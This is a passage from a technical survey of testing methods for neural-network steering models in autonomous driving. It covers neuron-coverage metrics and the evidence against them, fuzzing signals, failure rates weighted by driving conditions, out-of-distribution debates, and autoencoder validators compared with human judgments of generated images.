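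To justify the measure, Tian and colleagues checked whether coverage varies with the model's output. They computed the Spearman rank correlation between each image's coverage and the steering angle, which is 1 if the two always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and 0 if there is no such tendency. It was −0.10 for Chauffeur, −0.11 for Rambo and 0.78 for Epoch. All three are statistically significant, but with so many images this shows only that they are not exactly zero. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in rank that the two quantities have in common, which is about 1% for Chauffeur and Rambo and 61% for Epoch. Chauffeur's two parts have correlations of opposite sign, 0.28 and −0.10.

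For Epoch, neuron coverage correlates strongly with steering angle, not steering error. A model that activated more neurons on sharp bends would show the same correlation even if it took every bend perfectly.

### Finer measures

Neuron coverage records only whether a neuron has crossed one line. Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed measures that record how far it went. They first run the training images through the network and note each neuron's lowest and highest output, $\text{low}_n$ and $\text{high}_n$. Then they cut that range into $k$ equal sections $S_1^n,\dots,S_k^n$ and count how many the tests reach:

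$$\text{KMNC}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{S_i^n:\ \text{out}(n,x)\in S_i^n\ \text{for some}\ x\in T\}|}{k\,|N|}.$$

This is k-multisection neuron coverage, computed here from the raw outputs. Two companion measures count neurons whose outputs fall outside the range. If $U$ is the set of neurons whose output rises above $\text{high}_n$ on some test, and $L$ is the set whose output falls below $\text{low}_n$ on some test, then neuron boundary coverage is $(|U|+|L|)/(2|N|)$ and strong neuron activation coverage is $|U|/|N|$.

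As an example, suppose a single neuron's output ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and that range is divided into $k=5$ equal sections. Four test images produce outputs of 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. The first three fall into two of the five sections, so k-multisection coverage is 40%. The fourth is above the range, so boundary coverage is 50% and strong activation coverage is 100%.

All the limits come from activations on the training data, so one unusual training image, such as one with the sun in the lens, can widen a neuron's range and make the boundary harder to cross. Retraining also changes the limits, so the same test images can score differently on the new version of the model. Another drawback, noted in *DeepGini* (2019), is that a single image falls in one section of nearly every neuron's range, so almost all single images have the same k-multisection coverage. This means the measure can't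 be used to pick the most useful image from a set of tests, although it can describe the set as a whole.

### The analogy with code coverage

The argument for all these measures comes from testing ordinary software. A test cannot reveal a fault in a line of code that it never runs, so testers track which lines and branches their tests have reached. Ma and colleagues cite a European space-software standard that requires 100% statement coverage for its two most critical levels. Code coverage doesn't help with a network, because every image runs the same lines of code, so Pei and colleagues used neurons instead of lines. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, a survey of 89 papers, state the assumption behind the approach, which is that exploring more of a model's behaviour makes finding errors more likely.

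The analogy with code coverage is weaker than it looks. A line of code that does not run has no effect on the result, but a neuron just under the threshold still passes its value to the next layer. Tests therefore exercise many neurons that the measure counts as uncovered. Neuron coverage also doesn't measure which neurons have been active together. If one neuron responds to wet asphalt and another to oncoming headlights, two easy images cover both, but the model may still fail when headlights reflect off a wet road.

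Ma and colleagues supported the analogy by adding adversarial examples to existing test sets. Adversarial examples are images with tiny changes computed to make a network err. Coverage rose on most of their measures, and they took this as a sign that higher coverage may mean a better chance of detecting defects. The experiment shows that adding images the network gets wrong raises coverage, but a fuzzer guided by coverage relies on the converse, that the network tends to err on images that raise coverage.

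Harel-Canada and colleagues cite earlier work that found no strong correlation, even for ordinary programs, between code coverage and the ability of tests to detect faults.

### Experiments that looked for the link

In *From Neuron Coverage to Steering Angle*, Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) applied realistic transformations to images for a trained driving network and examined the effect on both its neuron coverage and its output. Measuring both is the right design because it tests whether they are connected rather than assuming it.

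Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments. They used eight networks, including two DAVE-2 models from Pei and colleagues, and two standard attacks that search for adversarial examples. They added to each attack a term that rewards spreading activity evenly over a layer, which normally raises coverage, and varied its weight. This produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each. They then correlated coverage with the share of images on which the attack succeeded, for every combination of network, attack and threshold.

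Of the 64 correlations, 33 were negative and only two were strongly positive (0.7 or more), both from one small network for handwritten digits. For the two driving networks, correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. Images also tended to be less natural when coverage was higher.

These results are strong evidence against maximising coverage, but they do not show that coverage is unrelated to failures in general. The added coverage term competes with the attack. As its weight rose from 0 to 100,000, the average success rate fell from 65% to 35%, so some negative correlation was built into the method. On the original DAVE-2 design, the term raised coverage by an average of only 4% of its starting value at a threshold of 0.2, and lowered it at 0.5 and 0.75. Such small changes in coverage could easily hide a real relationship. The definition of failure is also rough. The team sorted steering angles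 into bands two degrees wide, so a change of 0.2 degrees counts as a failure if it crosses the edge of a band, while a change of 1.8 degrees within a band does not.

*Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) offers an explanation for the earlier successes. When a coverage measure divides the space of activations finely, adversarial examples exist nearly everywhere in that space, while natural images are sparse. Tools that reported both high coverage and many faults probably found the faults because they searched for errors, not because they increased coverage. This explanation fits DeepXplore well, because its objective combines disagreement between models with activating new neurons, and either part could have produced a failure.

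Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, retrained models on images from Xie and colleagues' coverage-guided fuzzer and found that the models' quality did not consistently rise with coverage. The fuzzer was also less effective than projected gradient descent, a gradient-based attack. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the work and confirmed that conclusion. The comparison with a gradient attack matters less for road images, because the tester wants to know whether coverage helps to choose among fog, blur and low light.

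### The replies

Some researchers responded by designing better measures. *NPC* (2022) concedes that nobody knows whether activating one more neuron triggers a new decision, and it follows paths meant to represent the network's decision logic. Another proposal, neural coverage (NLC), drops thresholds and measures how widely the outputs in each layer vary and how they vary together.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, found that NLC lacks properties that make coverage useful. If two tests drive a neuron to +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests at +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, so the larger test set gets a lower score. NLC's designers avoid this by ignoring any test that would reduce the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. Starting with ±5 and then adding ±10 gives 62.5, while the reverse order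 gives 100. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images, the score varied by up to 10.4%. The last layer contributed more than 89% of the total in every network they tried, although NLC is meant to describe all the layers.

Kim and colleagues still defend the idea of coverage. They argue that its critics and supporters have both tested it against adversarial examples, which are the wrong faults. Developers also make ordinary mistakes, such as bad training settings or errors in the code, and a good test set should expose those. To check this, one can plant such mistakes and count how many of the faulty networks, called mutants, the tests detect. In a trial with 101 mutants, an ordinary test set detected 44. A version with small adversarial changes that had not altered the original model's predictions detected 46. The two results are close enough to show that images the current model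 passes can expose faults in another version about as well as the ordinary test set. That is a sensible reason to keep some passing images, whatever signal selected them.

### Other signals

Surprise is the measure most closely related to neuron coverage. *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* (2018) argues that novelty matters most in relation to the training data, since a model is more likely to err on unfamiliar inputs. The tool records the network's activations for the training images and estimates how densely they lie around the activations for a new image. The lower the density, the higher the surprise. To measure coverage, the tester sets an upper limit on surprise, divides the range below it into buckets and counts how many the test images reach. Surprise uses the actual activation values instead of reducing them to "on" and "off", but it does not distinguish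 a rare but drivable road from a grey rectangle, because both are unfamiliar.

Vekariya and colleagues provide the best evidence on using surprise to guide a fuzzer. They compared seven signals, and none was consistently best. Two versions of surprise coverage averaged about two and a half hours per run, far less than neuron coverage, and found failures that were about as useful for retraining. But all 84 setups used some signal, so the similar results may mean that the transformations were mainly responsible for the failures and that a fuzzer with no feedback would have done nearly as well.

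Output uncertainty can guide the search without using neuron activations. *DeepGini* ranks images by $1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability the model assigns to class $i$. If a traffic-light classifier gives red and green 0.5 each for one image, and 0.9 and 0.1 for another, the images score 0.5 and 0.18, so the first is the better one to alter further. A network that outputs a single steering angle has no class probabilities, so a tester would have to train several copies and use the spread of their answers. Like differential testing, this misses mistakes that all the copies share.

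Distance to failure measures how close an image comes to violating the driving property. If the property allows a change of two degrees, an image that shifts the steering by 1.8 degrees is nearly a failure and one that shifts it by 0.3 is not. The fuzzer keeps the first image and alters it again, even if it activated no new neuron. This method searches directly for violations and doesn't need access to the weights. However, the fuzzer can keep adding fog to an image of the same bend, so it needs a cap on the number of turns each seed gets.

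Random selection takes almost no computation, which leaves more time for running images. *Fuzzing the brain*, which tests models that control electrical stimulation of nerves, is a good example to follow because it compares eleven strategies, including simple ones with no coverage signal. For a steering model, the best first choice seems to be guiding the search by distance to failure, with a cap per seed, and running random selection alongside it as a check.

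### What to report

An engineer can learn very little from a coverage percentage alone. For each transformation, the main result should be the number of different seeds that led to a failure and the mildest setting that caused one, alongside the same figures from an unguided run of equal length. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting any coverage figures layer by layer, since a single total can hide a layer that the tests barely covered. Tools can compute coverage with little effort. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) provide one that computes neuron coverage and its main variants together.

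Planting faults in the model is a more demanding check. A tester could train one copy without any night images and another with some steering labels reversed, then see whether the generated tests distinguish these copies from the sound model. If they do not, 95% coverage is no reason to trust the tests.

The report should also list the driving conditions that the tests included. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, ask what perfect structural coverage would reveal about the response to rare inputs, and note that accidents involve several conditions at once. If a tester distinguishes four kinds of weather, three light levels and three road shapes, there are 12 pairs of weather and light, 12 of weather and shape, and 9 of light and shape. The report could then state that the tests included 30 of these 33 pairs and that none had snow at night,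 which an engineer can act on. *S3C Spatial Semantic Scene Coverage for Autonomous Vehicles* goes further. It turns each camera image into a graph of the objects in the scene and their positions, and counts which arrangements a dataset contains. Unlike neuron coverage, this count does not change when the developer retrains the network.

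## Why the tests do not depend on the training distribution

With augmentation or fuzzing, a tester can check a model on snow at night even if nobody recorded snow at night. Held-out testing cannot do this, because its images come from the same recordings as the training images. The generated tests are independent of the training distribution only in this narrow sense, and the tester gives up some useful information to get that independence.

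### An average and a counterexample

Machine-learning researchers traditionally assume that their data are "i.i.d.", short for independent and identically distributed. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains this as the assumption that all training and test examples come from the same data-generating distribution, each independently of the others. Call that distribution $P$. For a steering model $f$, a held-out test estimates the average error under $P$,

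$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,\theta)\sim P}\left[(f(x)-\theta)^2\right],$$

where $x$ is an image and $\theta$ is the driver's angle. If the developer records the test images on a foggy coast instead of in a desert, $P$ changes and so does $R_P(f)$, although the model is the same.

A generated test checks a property, for example

$$|f(\tau(x))-f(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x\in D\text{ and every }\tau\in T.$$

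Here $D$ is the set of road images that the property covers, $T$ is the set of permitted transformations, such as fog up to a given density, and $\delta$ is the tolerance. The statement does not include $P$. Because it covers every image in $D$, a single violation refutes it, however rarely a camera would record such an image.

A violation also gives a lower bound on the model's error, even when the tester doesn't know the correct angle. Suppose the fog leaves the correct angle unchanged. If both outputs were within $\delta/2$ of that angle, they would be within $\delta$ of each other. So when they differ by more than $\delta$, at least one of them is wrong by more than $\delta/2$. With a tolerance of two degrees, for example, a violation means the model is more than one degree off on at least one of the two images, clear or foggy.

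Only the rule for passing is independent of $P$. The results still depend on $P$ indirectly, because the model was trained on images from $P$, and a model trained on plenty of fog will probably pass more fog tests.

The tester gives up a statistical guarantee. If a model passes on 10,000 images drawn independently from $P$, a statistician can be 95% confident that its failure rate under $P$ is below about 0.03%, or three divided by the number of images. (The real guarantee is weaker, because neighbouring frames from one video are nearly identical.) If the model passes 10,000 generated tests, the tester knows that the property held for those images but can't estimate the failure rate on others. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, distinguish testing, which means trying a system in several conditions and observing it, from verification.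 To verify the property above, an engineer would have to prove it for every image in $D$. When Tian and colleagues wrote *DeepTest*, they knew of no technique that could verify a rich set of properties on networks of realistic size.

The argument also requires someone to decide which images belong in $D$, since a violation counts only if the altered image does. The natural starting point is the operational design domain, the carmakers' term for the conditions in which a system is meant to drive. But "light fog" in that domain describes weather, while the test uses a picture of it. Tian and colleagues admit that their rain and fog images may not be exactly reproducible in reality, because real rain and fog depend on things like the sun's position and the size of the raindrops. Strictly speaking, a failure on such an image refutes the property only for artificial fog. To extend the conclusion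 to real fog, the tester has to argue that the two are similar enough, which can't be established from $P$.

### Two failures or two thousand

Suppose a held-out set contains 10,000 frames, ten of them foggy, and the model fails on 20% of foggy frames. The set then exposes about two failures in fog. If the tester instead adds fog to all 10,000 frames, and the artificial fog is as hard for the model as real fog, the model fails on about 2,000 of them.

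Two failures in ten frames are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate is 20%, the model has an 11% chance of getting all ten frames right, in which case the developer sees no problem. With 10,000 foggy frames, the range would shrink to less than one percentage point either side of 20% if the frames were independent, but it is somewhat wider because many of them show the same stretches of road. 2,000 failures are also enough for an engineer to sort and look for a pattern to investigate, such as most of them occurring on left-hand bends.

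Real datasets are much like this example. In *A-BDD*, Assion, Gressner and colleagues (2024) found fewer than 20 foggy images among the roughly 8,000 in BDD100K, a large driving dataset, that have a label for every pixel. They selected 1,820 clear daytime images and made 35 altered versions of each, covering seven kinds of weather and light at five strengths. Of the resulting 63,700 images, 9,100 show dense fog. The team could keep the original labels because most of the effects do not hide or change objects much.

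Many datasets have less fog than BDD100K. According to *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025), the vast majority of public driving datasets contain no foggy scenes, and visibility is still fairly good in the few that do.

Adding fog to a clear image also isolates the fog's effect on the model. Recorded foggy frames usually show different roads and traffic from the clear ones, so a higher error in fog may come from the fog or from sharper bends. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset made in the driving simulator CARLA, avoids this problem by providing three foggy versions of its clear camera images. If the model is right on the clear version and wrong on a foggy one, the fog caused the error. A tester can make the same comparison by adding fog to real seed images.

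### From failure counts to a failure rate on the road

The 2,000 failures do not mean that the model fails on a fifth of the frames it will meet. The tester put fog in every image, and roads are seldom foggy. To estimate the failure rate on the road, the tester needs the share of driving $w_c$ that takes place in each condition $c$ and the model's failure rate $r_c$ in that condition:

$$R_{\text{road}}=\sum_c w_c\,r_c.$$

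*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) develops a finer version of this sum. The method divides the possible inputs into small cells, estimates how robust the classifier is in each, and combines the estimates according to the operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. The result is a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level. The paper demonstrates the method on simplified cases.

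*Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues, 2019) cites a figure of 0.01% for how often thick fog occurs in typical driving in North America. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Condition | Share of driving | Failure rate in that condition | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 94.99% | 0.1% | 0.095% |
| Rain | 5% | 2% | 0.100% |
| Thick fog | 0.01% | 20% | 0.002% |
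| All driving | 100% | | 0.197% |

The model fails on about 0.2% of frames on the road, and thick fog accounts for about 1% of those failures. A test set with equal numbers of clear, rainy and foggy images would show a failure rate of 7.4%, about 37 times the rate on the road.

If the carmaker starts selling in a place where thick fog makes up 1% of driving and clear weather 94%, the road failure rate doubles to 0.094 + 0.100 + 0.200, or 0.394%. The tester can calculate this without running any new images. The tester could not have predicted the change from a held-out average for the old market, because that average mixes the conditions in the old proportions.

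The share of each weather type has to come from weather records or ordinary driving logs. A dataset's own proportions can be far off, especially if it was built to study bad weather. Bijelic's team labelled about 5,500 frames in clear weather and 1,000 in dense fog to balance the types of scene, so fog is much more common in their labelled frames than in normal driving.

A fuzzer's results are too distorted to supply the failure rate $r_c$, so the tester should apply the transformation to randomly chosen seeds and use each fog density about as often as it occurs. Even then, fog added to an image of a sunny afternoon only approximates real fog, which often comes at dawn, when headlights are on and traffic is lighter.

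A fault that adds little to the weighted sum can still be serious. In thick fog the model is wrong on 20% of frames, which at ten frames per second means two wrong outputs every second on average. The weighted sum is the right number for comparing two models over a year of ordinary driving, but an engineer deciding whether the car may drive in fog at all should look at the row for fog.

### What still ties the tests to the data

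Most fuzzers start from seed images taken from the dataset on which the developers trained or evaluated the model. Tian and colleagues added fog to Udacity's recordings, so they tested how the models steer on Udacity's roads in fog. Adding fog, blur or rotation cannot create a roundabout if the recordings contain none. Riccio and Tonella likewise note that generators that alter pixels may never produce images that differ much from their seeds. The choice of seeds can narrow the tests further. Assion and colleagues left out night images because they had not optimised their effects for darkness, so none of their 9,100 foggy images shows fog at night.

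The test oracle can also make the results depend on $P$. *DeepTest* uses a tolerance that grows with the model's error on the original images, so an error of 0.06 gives a limit of 13.7 degrees at λ = 5. If the tester switches to a set of originals with more bends, on which the same model has an error of 0.12, the limit rises to 19.4 degrees. A foggy image on which the model steers 16 degrees away from the human would fail with the first set but pass with the second. A fixed tolerance in degrees removes this dependence.

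K-multisection coverage and related measures also take their limits from the training data. This dependence matters less because it affects which images the fuzzer keeps for further alteration, not whether an image passes.

Learned generators, including diffusion models, depend on their own training data. The snow in *DeepRoad* came from one video of one drive, so a model that fails there has failed on that town's snow, filmed by that camera. Many effects that look like plain formulas also contain a learned part. Assion and colleagues made their fog thicker with distance, using distances from DepthAnything, a neural network that estimates depth from a single picture. If that network places a distant lorry too close, the lorry will be more visible through the fog than it should be.

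The dependence that is easiest to overlook comes from the augmentations used in training. If the developers added artificial fog to their training images and the tester uses the same fog filter, the test images come from a distribution the model was trained on. The model may handle that filter and still fail in real fog. A tester should therefore find out which augmentations the developers used and choose a different implementation for the test.

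### Missing data or a defect

Some researchers do not regard independence from $P$ as an advantage. Dola and colleagues criticise several test generators, including *DeepTest*'s, because none checks whether its images follow the training distribution. Berend, Xie and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed case for such a check in *Cats are not fish*. They assume that a network has limited ability to handle data from outside the distribution it learned. A raw count of failures on generated images can therefore mix errors caused by flaws in the model, which they call meaningful errors, with errors on outliers that the model cannot handle because it never had suitable training data.

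The study covered 451 experimental configurations, 42 networks and 1.2 million test items. Taking the distribution into account in both testing and retraining gave results up to 21.5% better than retraining without it. That is the maximum across configurations, so the typical gain was smaller. The figure also concerns which failures are useful for retraining, and a failure that is not useful for retraining can still send a car off the road.

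In a shorter follow-up, *Distribution Awareness for AI System Testing*, Berend (2021) used a method called Outlier Exposure to score how unusual each image looks. Any image that scored above 99% of the training data counted as out-of-distribution. With neuron coverage as the guide, removing these images cut the number of errors on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, by 55%, from 24,646 to 10,983. Retraining on the remaining errors gave a model 10% more accurate on a separate set of errors than retraining on errors picked at random. Retraining only on the out-of-distribution errors lowered accuracy by 55% on average, which is a good reason to keep such images out of a training set.

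The same results cast doubt on using the score to decide which failures matter. On handwritten digits, again with neuron coverage, the number of errors fell by only 13%, while the number of correctly classified images that the fuzzer kept fell by 79%. These figures come from separate runs, so they don't show exactly what the score removed. Still, if "out-of-distribution" meant "beyond what the model can handle", one would expect the number of errors to fall more than the number of correctly classified images.

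The threshold is set so that 1% of the training images count as out-of-distribution. If 0.1% of the training images show fog, all of the foggy images could fall within that 1%. A tester using the threshold might then dismiss failures in fog as irrelevant, even though the developers had trained the model on foggy images.

*Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning* (2022) suggests calling methods of this kind "out-of-distribution-aware", since they flag outliers without considering the whole distribution. So they also don't supply the frequencies needed to calculate a failure rate on the road.

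A car must handle fog whether or not its training data contained any, which is the obvious reply to Berend and colleagues. The public will not care that a crash resulted from a gap in the recordings. NVIDIA's engineers rightly took this view in Las Vegas when they treated the car's worse driving in sunshine as a fault to fix. A model that fails for lack of data has still failed the test, and collecting or generating the missing data may fix it.

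Much of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of unfamiliar input. If a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is given a picture of a fish, no answer it gives can be right, and counting the error is pointless. Researchers call this novelty or semantic shift. A road in fog is an example of covariate shift, where the image looks different but a correct answer still exists. For a steering model, the correct answer is an angle, and the model can output any angle. Berend and colleagues' argument is therefore strong for semantic shift but weak for covariate shift.

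The model should not have to handle some road images, such as the uniformly grey frame, from which no human could steer either. This would be true even if the training set contained thousands of grey frames, so the exemption does not depend on $P$. A carmaker can also exclude thick fog from the operational design domain. Steering badly in thick fog then no longer violates the steering property, but the car must meet another requirement, which is to recognise thick fog and stop or hand over to the driver.

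### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, separate the two ideas formally. They write about runtime monitors, which are programs that watch a network in use and reject inputs that seem unsafe, but the distinction applies equally to sorting test failures. If $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer for input $x$, the scope of a model $f$ is the set of inputs it gets right:

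$$D_f=\{x\mid f(x)=\Omega(x)\}.$$

The in-distribution set $D_{\text{ID}}$ contains the inputs that come from the same distribution as the training data. $D_f$ depends on the model, while $D_{\text{ID}}$ depends only on the data and the task, so each set can contain inputs that the other lacks. A model may steer properly in fog that was absent from its training data and miss an ordinary bend in daylight. A monitor that rejects unfamiliar inputs will interrupt the good driving in fog and fail to catch the mistake in daylight.

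The edge of $D_{\text{ID}}$ is also hard to locate. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in steps and measured a network's accuracy, which fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightness factor rose from two to four. The network still classifies four out of five images correctly at factor two, but the definition does not determine whether those images belong to the distribution. Guérin and colleagues point out that only the training images are unquestionably inside it.

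To see how much this matters, they assumed a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs and counted how many of a network's errors it would catch. They tested two networks on each of 27 out-of-distribution datasets, which included unknown kinds of object, altered images and deliberate attacks. All the datasets used small photographs or house numbers, and none contained driving images. Even for unknown objects, the most favourable case, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most experiments. It did worse on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct answers.

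Based on the brightness figures, the network makes 630 errors on 10,000 original images and 4,480 on 10,000 copies at brightness factor three. If all the copies count as out-of-distribution, even a perfect detector, which flags exactly the copies, catches only 88% of the errors. It misses the 630 errors on the originals and rejects 5,520 copies that the network classified correctly.

Real detectors are far from perfect. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that common detectors measure whether an input produces unusual features inside the network or whether the network's prediction is uncertain, and that neither shows whether the input came from a different distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used its features to detect pictures of dogs. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is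 guessing and 1 is perfect, because the training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats. They also examined Outlier Exposure, the method in Berend's follow-up, and found that it does not solve the problem. A steering network could easily behave the same way, since learning to steer hardly requires it to distinguish thin fog from an overcast sky.

A fog failure stays on the list of failures whether or not missing training data caused it. A simpler way for an engineer to check for missing data is to look for fog in the training recordings, using weather records for the dates and places of the drives. If there is hardly any, collecting more is the first thing to try. If there are thousands of foggy frames and the model still steers wrongly, the labels, the network or the training procedure deserve a closer look.

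## Checking that generated images are valid and keep their label

A failure on a generated image counts against the model only if a person could have steered from that image and the expected answer still applies to it. Most fuzzers check neither condition. Researchers have built automatic checks, but several of them measure how closely an image resembles the training data rather than either condition.

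### Four questions about one image

Riccio and Tonella define a valid input as one to which a human expert can confidently assign a label from the task. People can't confidently assign an exact steering angle, such as 7.3 degrees, to a road image, so for a steering model it makes sense to ask instead whether a person can see where the lane goes. An image that passes this check can still look fake, and one that looks real can still need a different label from its seed. Whether the image is likely under the training distribution is a fourth, separate question.

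Suppose the training images all show marked roads in sunshine, and a generator alters a seed image of a straight road in one of these ways:

| Generated image | Likely under the training data? | Can a person see where the lane goes? | Realistic? | Is the seed's answer still right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thin, convincing fog | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same sunshine, but the road now bends left | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
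| White streaks drawn over a dry road as "rain" | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fog so thick that the frame is grey | No | No | Yes | Nobody can tell |

The left bend image does the most harm if nobody notices it, because a model that correctly steers left is then logged as a failure. Testers most want to keep the thin fog image, but a check based on resemblance to the training data will tend to reject it.

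### How an autoencoder works as a validator

The two best-known automatic validators both use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks that learns to compress images and rebuild them. The method has three steps:

1. Train the VAE on the images that the driving model was trained on. The encoder turns each image into the means and variances of a few normal distributions. The program draws a short list of numbers from these, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the list. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also keeps the distributions close to a standard normal one.
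2. Run each generated image through the VAE and measure how well it comes back. The short list cannot hold every detail, so the networks learn to preserve what is common in the training images. An unusual image usually comes back less accurately.
3. Set a threshold and reject the images that come back too badly.

One of these validators, SelfOracle, comes from Stocco and Calzana (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*. It measures the average squared difference between the image $x$ and its reconstruction $x'$, over the width $W$, the height $H$ and the $C$ colour channels:

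$$d(x,x')=\frac{1}{WHC}\sum_{i,j,c}\left(x_c[i,j]-x'_c[i,j]\right)^2.$$

The other, by Dola and colleagues, has a decoder that outputs a mean and a variance for each pixel. Its score is the probability of reconstructing the original image, so an image with a low score is classed as invalid.

The two validators also differ in how their thresholds are set. Dola and colleagues use a second dataset of known invalid images, which are the same size but show different things. For handwritten digits, they use pictures of clothing. They score both datasets, try a range of thresholds, and keep the one with the highest F-measure, which balances wrongly rejected digits against wrongly accepted clothes.

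SelfOracle sets its threshold without using invalid images, by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the reconstruction errors of the training images. The tester chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate ε, and SelfOracle sets the threshold so that a fraction ε of the fitted distribution lies above it. In one example with driving images, the fitted distribution has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. A false-alarm rate of 1% gives a threshold of about 0.065, and 0.01% gives about 0.086.

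Neither rule suits driving tests very well. Dola and colleagues' criteria would allow photographs of kitchens as the invalid dataset, but a threshold that separates roads from kitchens would be little help in detecting when fog hides the lane. SelfOracle's threshold contains no information about undrivable images.

Averaging over the whole frame also hides small changes that matter. In the earlier example, asphalt has a pixel value of 90 and lane markings have a value of 220. If the markings would fill 1% of the frame but are missing from the image, and the VAE restores them in its reconstruction, each of those pixels is off by about half the scale. With pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that adds only 0.0026 to the error, far too little to push an ordinary image over either threshold.

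Stocco and Calzana designed SelfOracle to warn that a moving car is about to crash or leave the road, not to check whether images are valid. They wanted it to react to images that the driving model handles badly. With a DAVE-2 model in simulated rain, snow, fog and darkness, the VAE version at the 1% setting raised an alarm in 107 of the 196 short stretches of driving that preceded a crash or departure from the road. A tester who used this alarm to discard invalid images would therefore lose more than half of those stretches. Some may have been too dark or too wet for a person as well, but the alarm doesn't show which.

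### How many generated tests a VAE rejects

Dola and colleagues applied their validator to tests from DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, a tool that combines ordinary test runs with symbolic reasoning about the network. They used four networks for handwritten digits and four for house numbers. On average, the validator classified 42% of the tests as invalid, including every test from DeepConcolic.

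The share of invalid images varies widely between networks. DeepXplore's lighting change produced 94% and 63% invalid images for two of the digit networks and under 1% for the other two. The choice of validator matters at least as much. The VAE rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's digit images for three networks and under 1% for the fourth. PixelCNN++, another kind of generative model, rejected all of them when Dola and colleagues used it instead.

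They also compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests for every combination of eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures. The invalid tests covered at least as much as the valid ones in 72% of these comparisons. DeepConcolic inflates this percentage because it produced no valid tests, so all 32 of its comparisons were counted in favor of the invalid tests. In the other 64, according to the published coverage figures, the invalid tests matched or exceeded the valid ones 38 times (59%), mostly with DeepXplore.

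On a small digit-recognition network, the first 100 valid images from DeepXplore covered 69% of the neurons and the first 100 invalid ones covered 67%, but the two sets together covered 81%. A fuzzer that keeps every image that raises coverage would therefore have kept some of the invalid ones.

To generate more valid images, Dola and colleagues added the VAE's score to the objective that DeepXplore maximises. This gave 5.6 times as many valid digit images and 1.6 times as many valid house-number images. But they also used the same VAE to judge validity, so the result doesn't show that people would recognise more of the images.

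### What people said about the same kinds of images

Riccio and Tonella asked 220 people that question. They collected misclassified images from five generators. Each generator supplied 100 images made from a handwritten five and 100 made from a five on a house, and four of the generators also supplied 20 made from a photograph of a pizza. Two people looked at each image and either named what it showed or said that it didn't belong. Riccio and Tonella discarded the images if the two people disagreed about validity.

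The two automatic validators accepted 84% of the images on average, but acceptance rates varied widely. In the results selected here, Sinvad is a generator that alters the internal code of a generative model, and DeepJanus is one that redraws the outline of a digit.

| Generator and images | Valid by Dola and colleagues' validator | Valid by SelfOracle | Valid to people | Valid images that kept their label |
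|---|---|---|---|---|
| DLFuzz, handwritten digits | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| DeepXplore, handwritten digits | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| DeepJanus, house numbers | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| Sinvad, house numbers | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Sinvad, everyday photographs | 100% | 100% | 60% | 83% |

The DLFuzz row changes how one should read the 42%. Every digit in the training set has a perfectly black background, so DLFuzz's faint noise makes an image very unusual for the VAE and hardly bothers a person. Many of the tests that Dola and colleagues counted as invalid were probably images that anyone could read. (The study's own breakdown of agreement doesn't quite match the table: it has SelfOracle accepting all 99 of the DLFuzz digits on which people agreed.)

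Riccio and Tonella report that the validators agreed with people 78% of the time, which they call a good match. But accepting every image would have scored about 88% on the same measure, because people found most of the images valid. Of the 95 images that people rejected, Dola and colleagues' validator also rejected 40 and SelfOracle rejected 29. All 29 were house numbers generated by DeepJanus, and SelfOracle rejected almost every image in that group. Neither validator rejected any of the digits or everyday photographs that people had rejected.

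A valid image can still have the wrong label. Averaged over the generators, only 38% of the valid house-number images still showed a five. All of these images had been included in the study as failures because the network classified them as something other than five. But if Sinvad has changed the five into what people read as a one, and the network classifies it as a one, the network is correct and the image is not a real failure. A VAE cannot detect this because the new image is an ordinary house number.

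Neither study included driving images, but their explanations seem likely to apply to them. Fog in a dataset recorded in sunshine is a little like noise on a black background, and a generator that bends a straight road does what Sinvad did to the five. It is less clear whether a VAE would reject too many road images or too few. Riccio and Tonella think the validators accepted every everyday photograph because a VAE trained on such varied pictures can reconstruct almost anything. Road recordings are more varied than digits but much less varied than those photographs.

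### Checks on driving images

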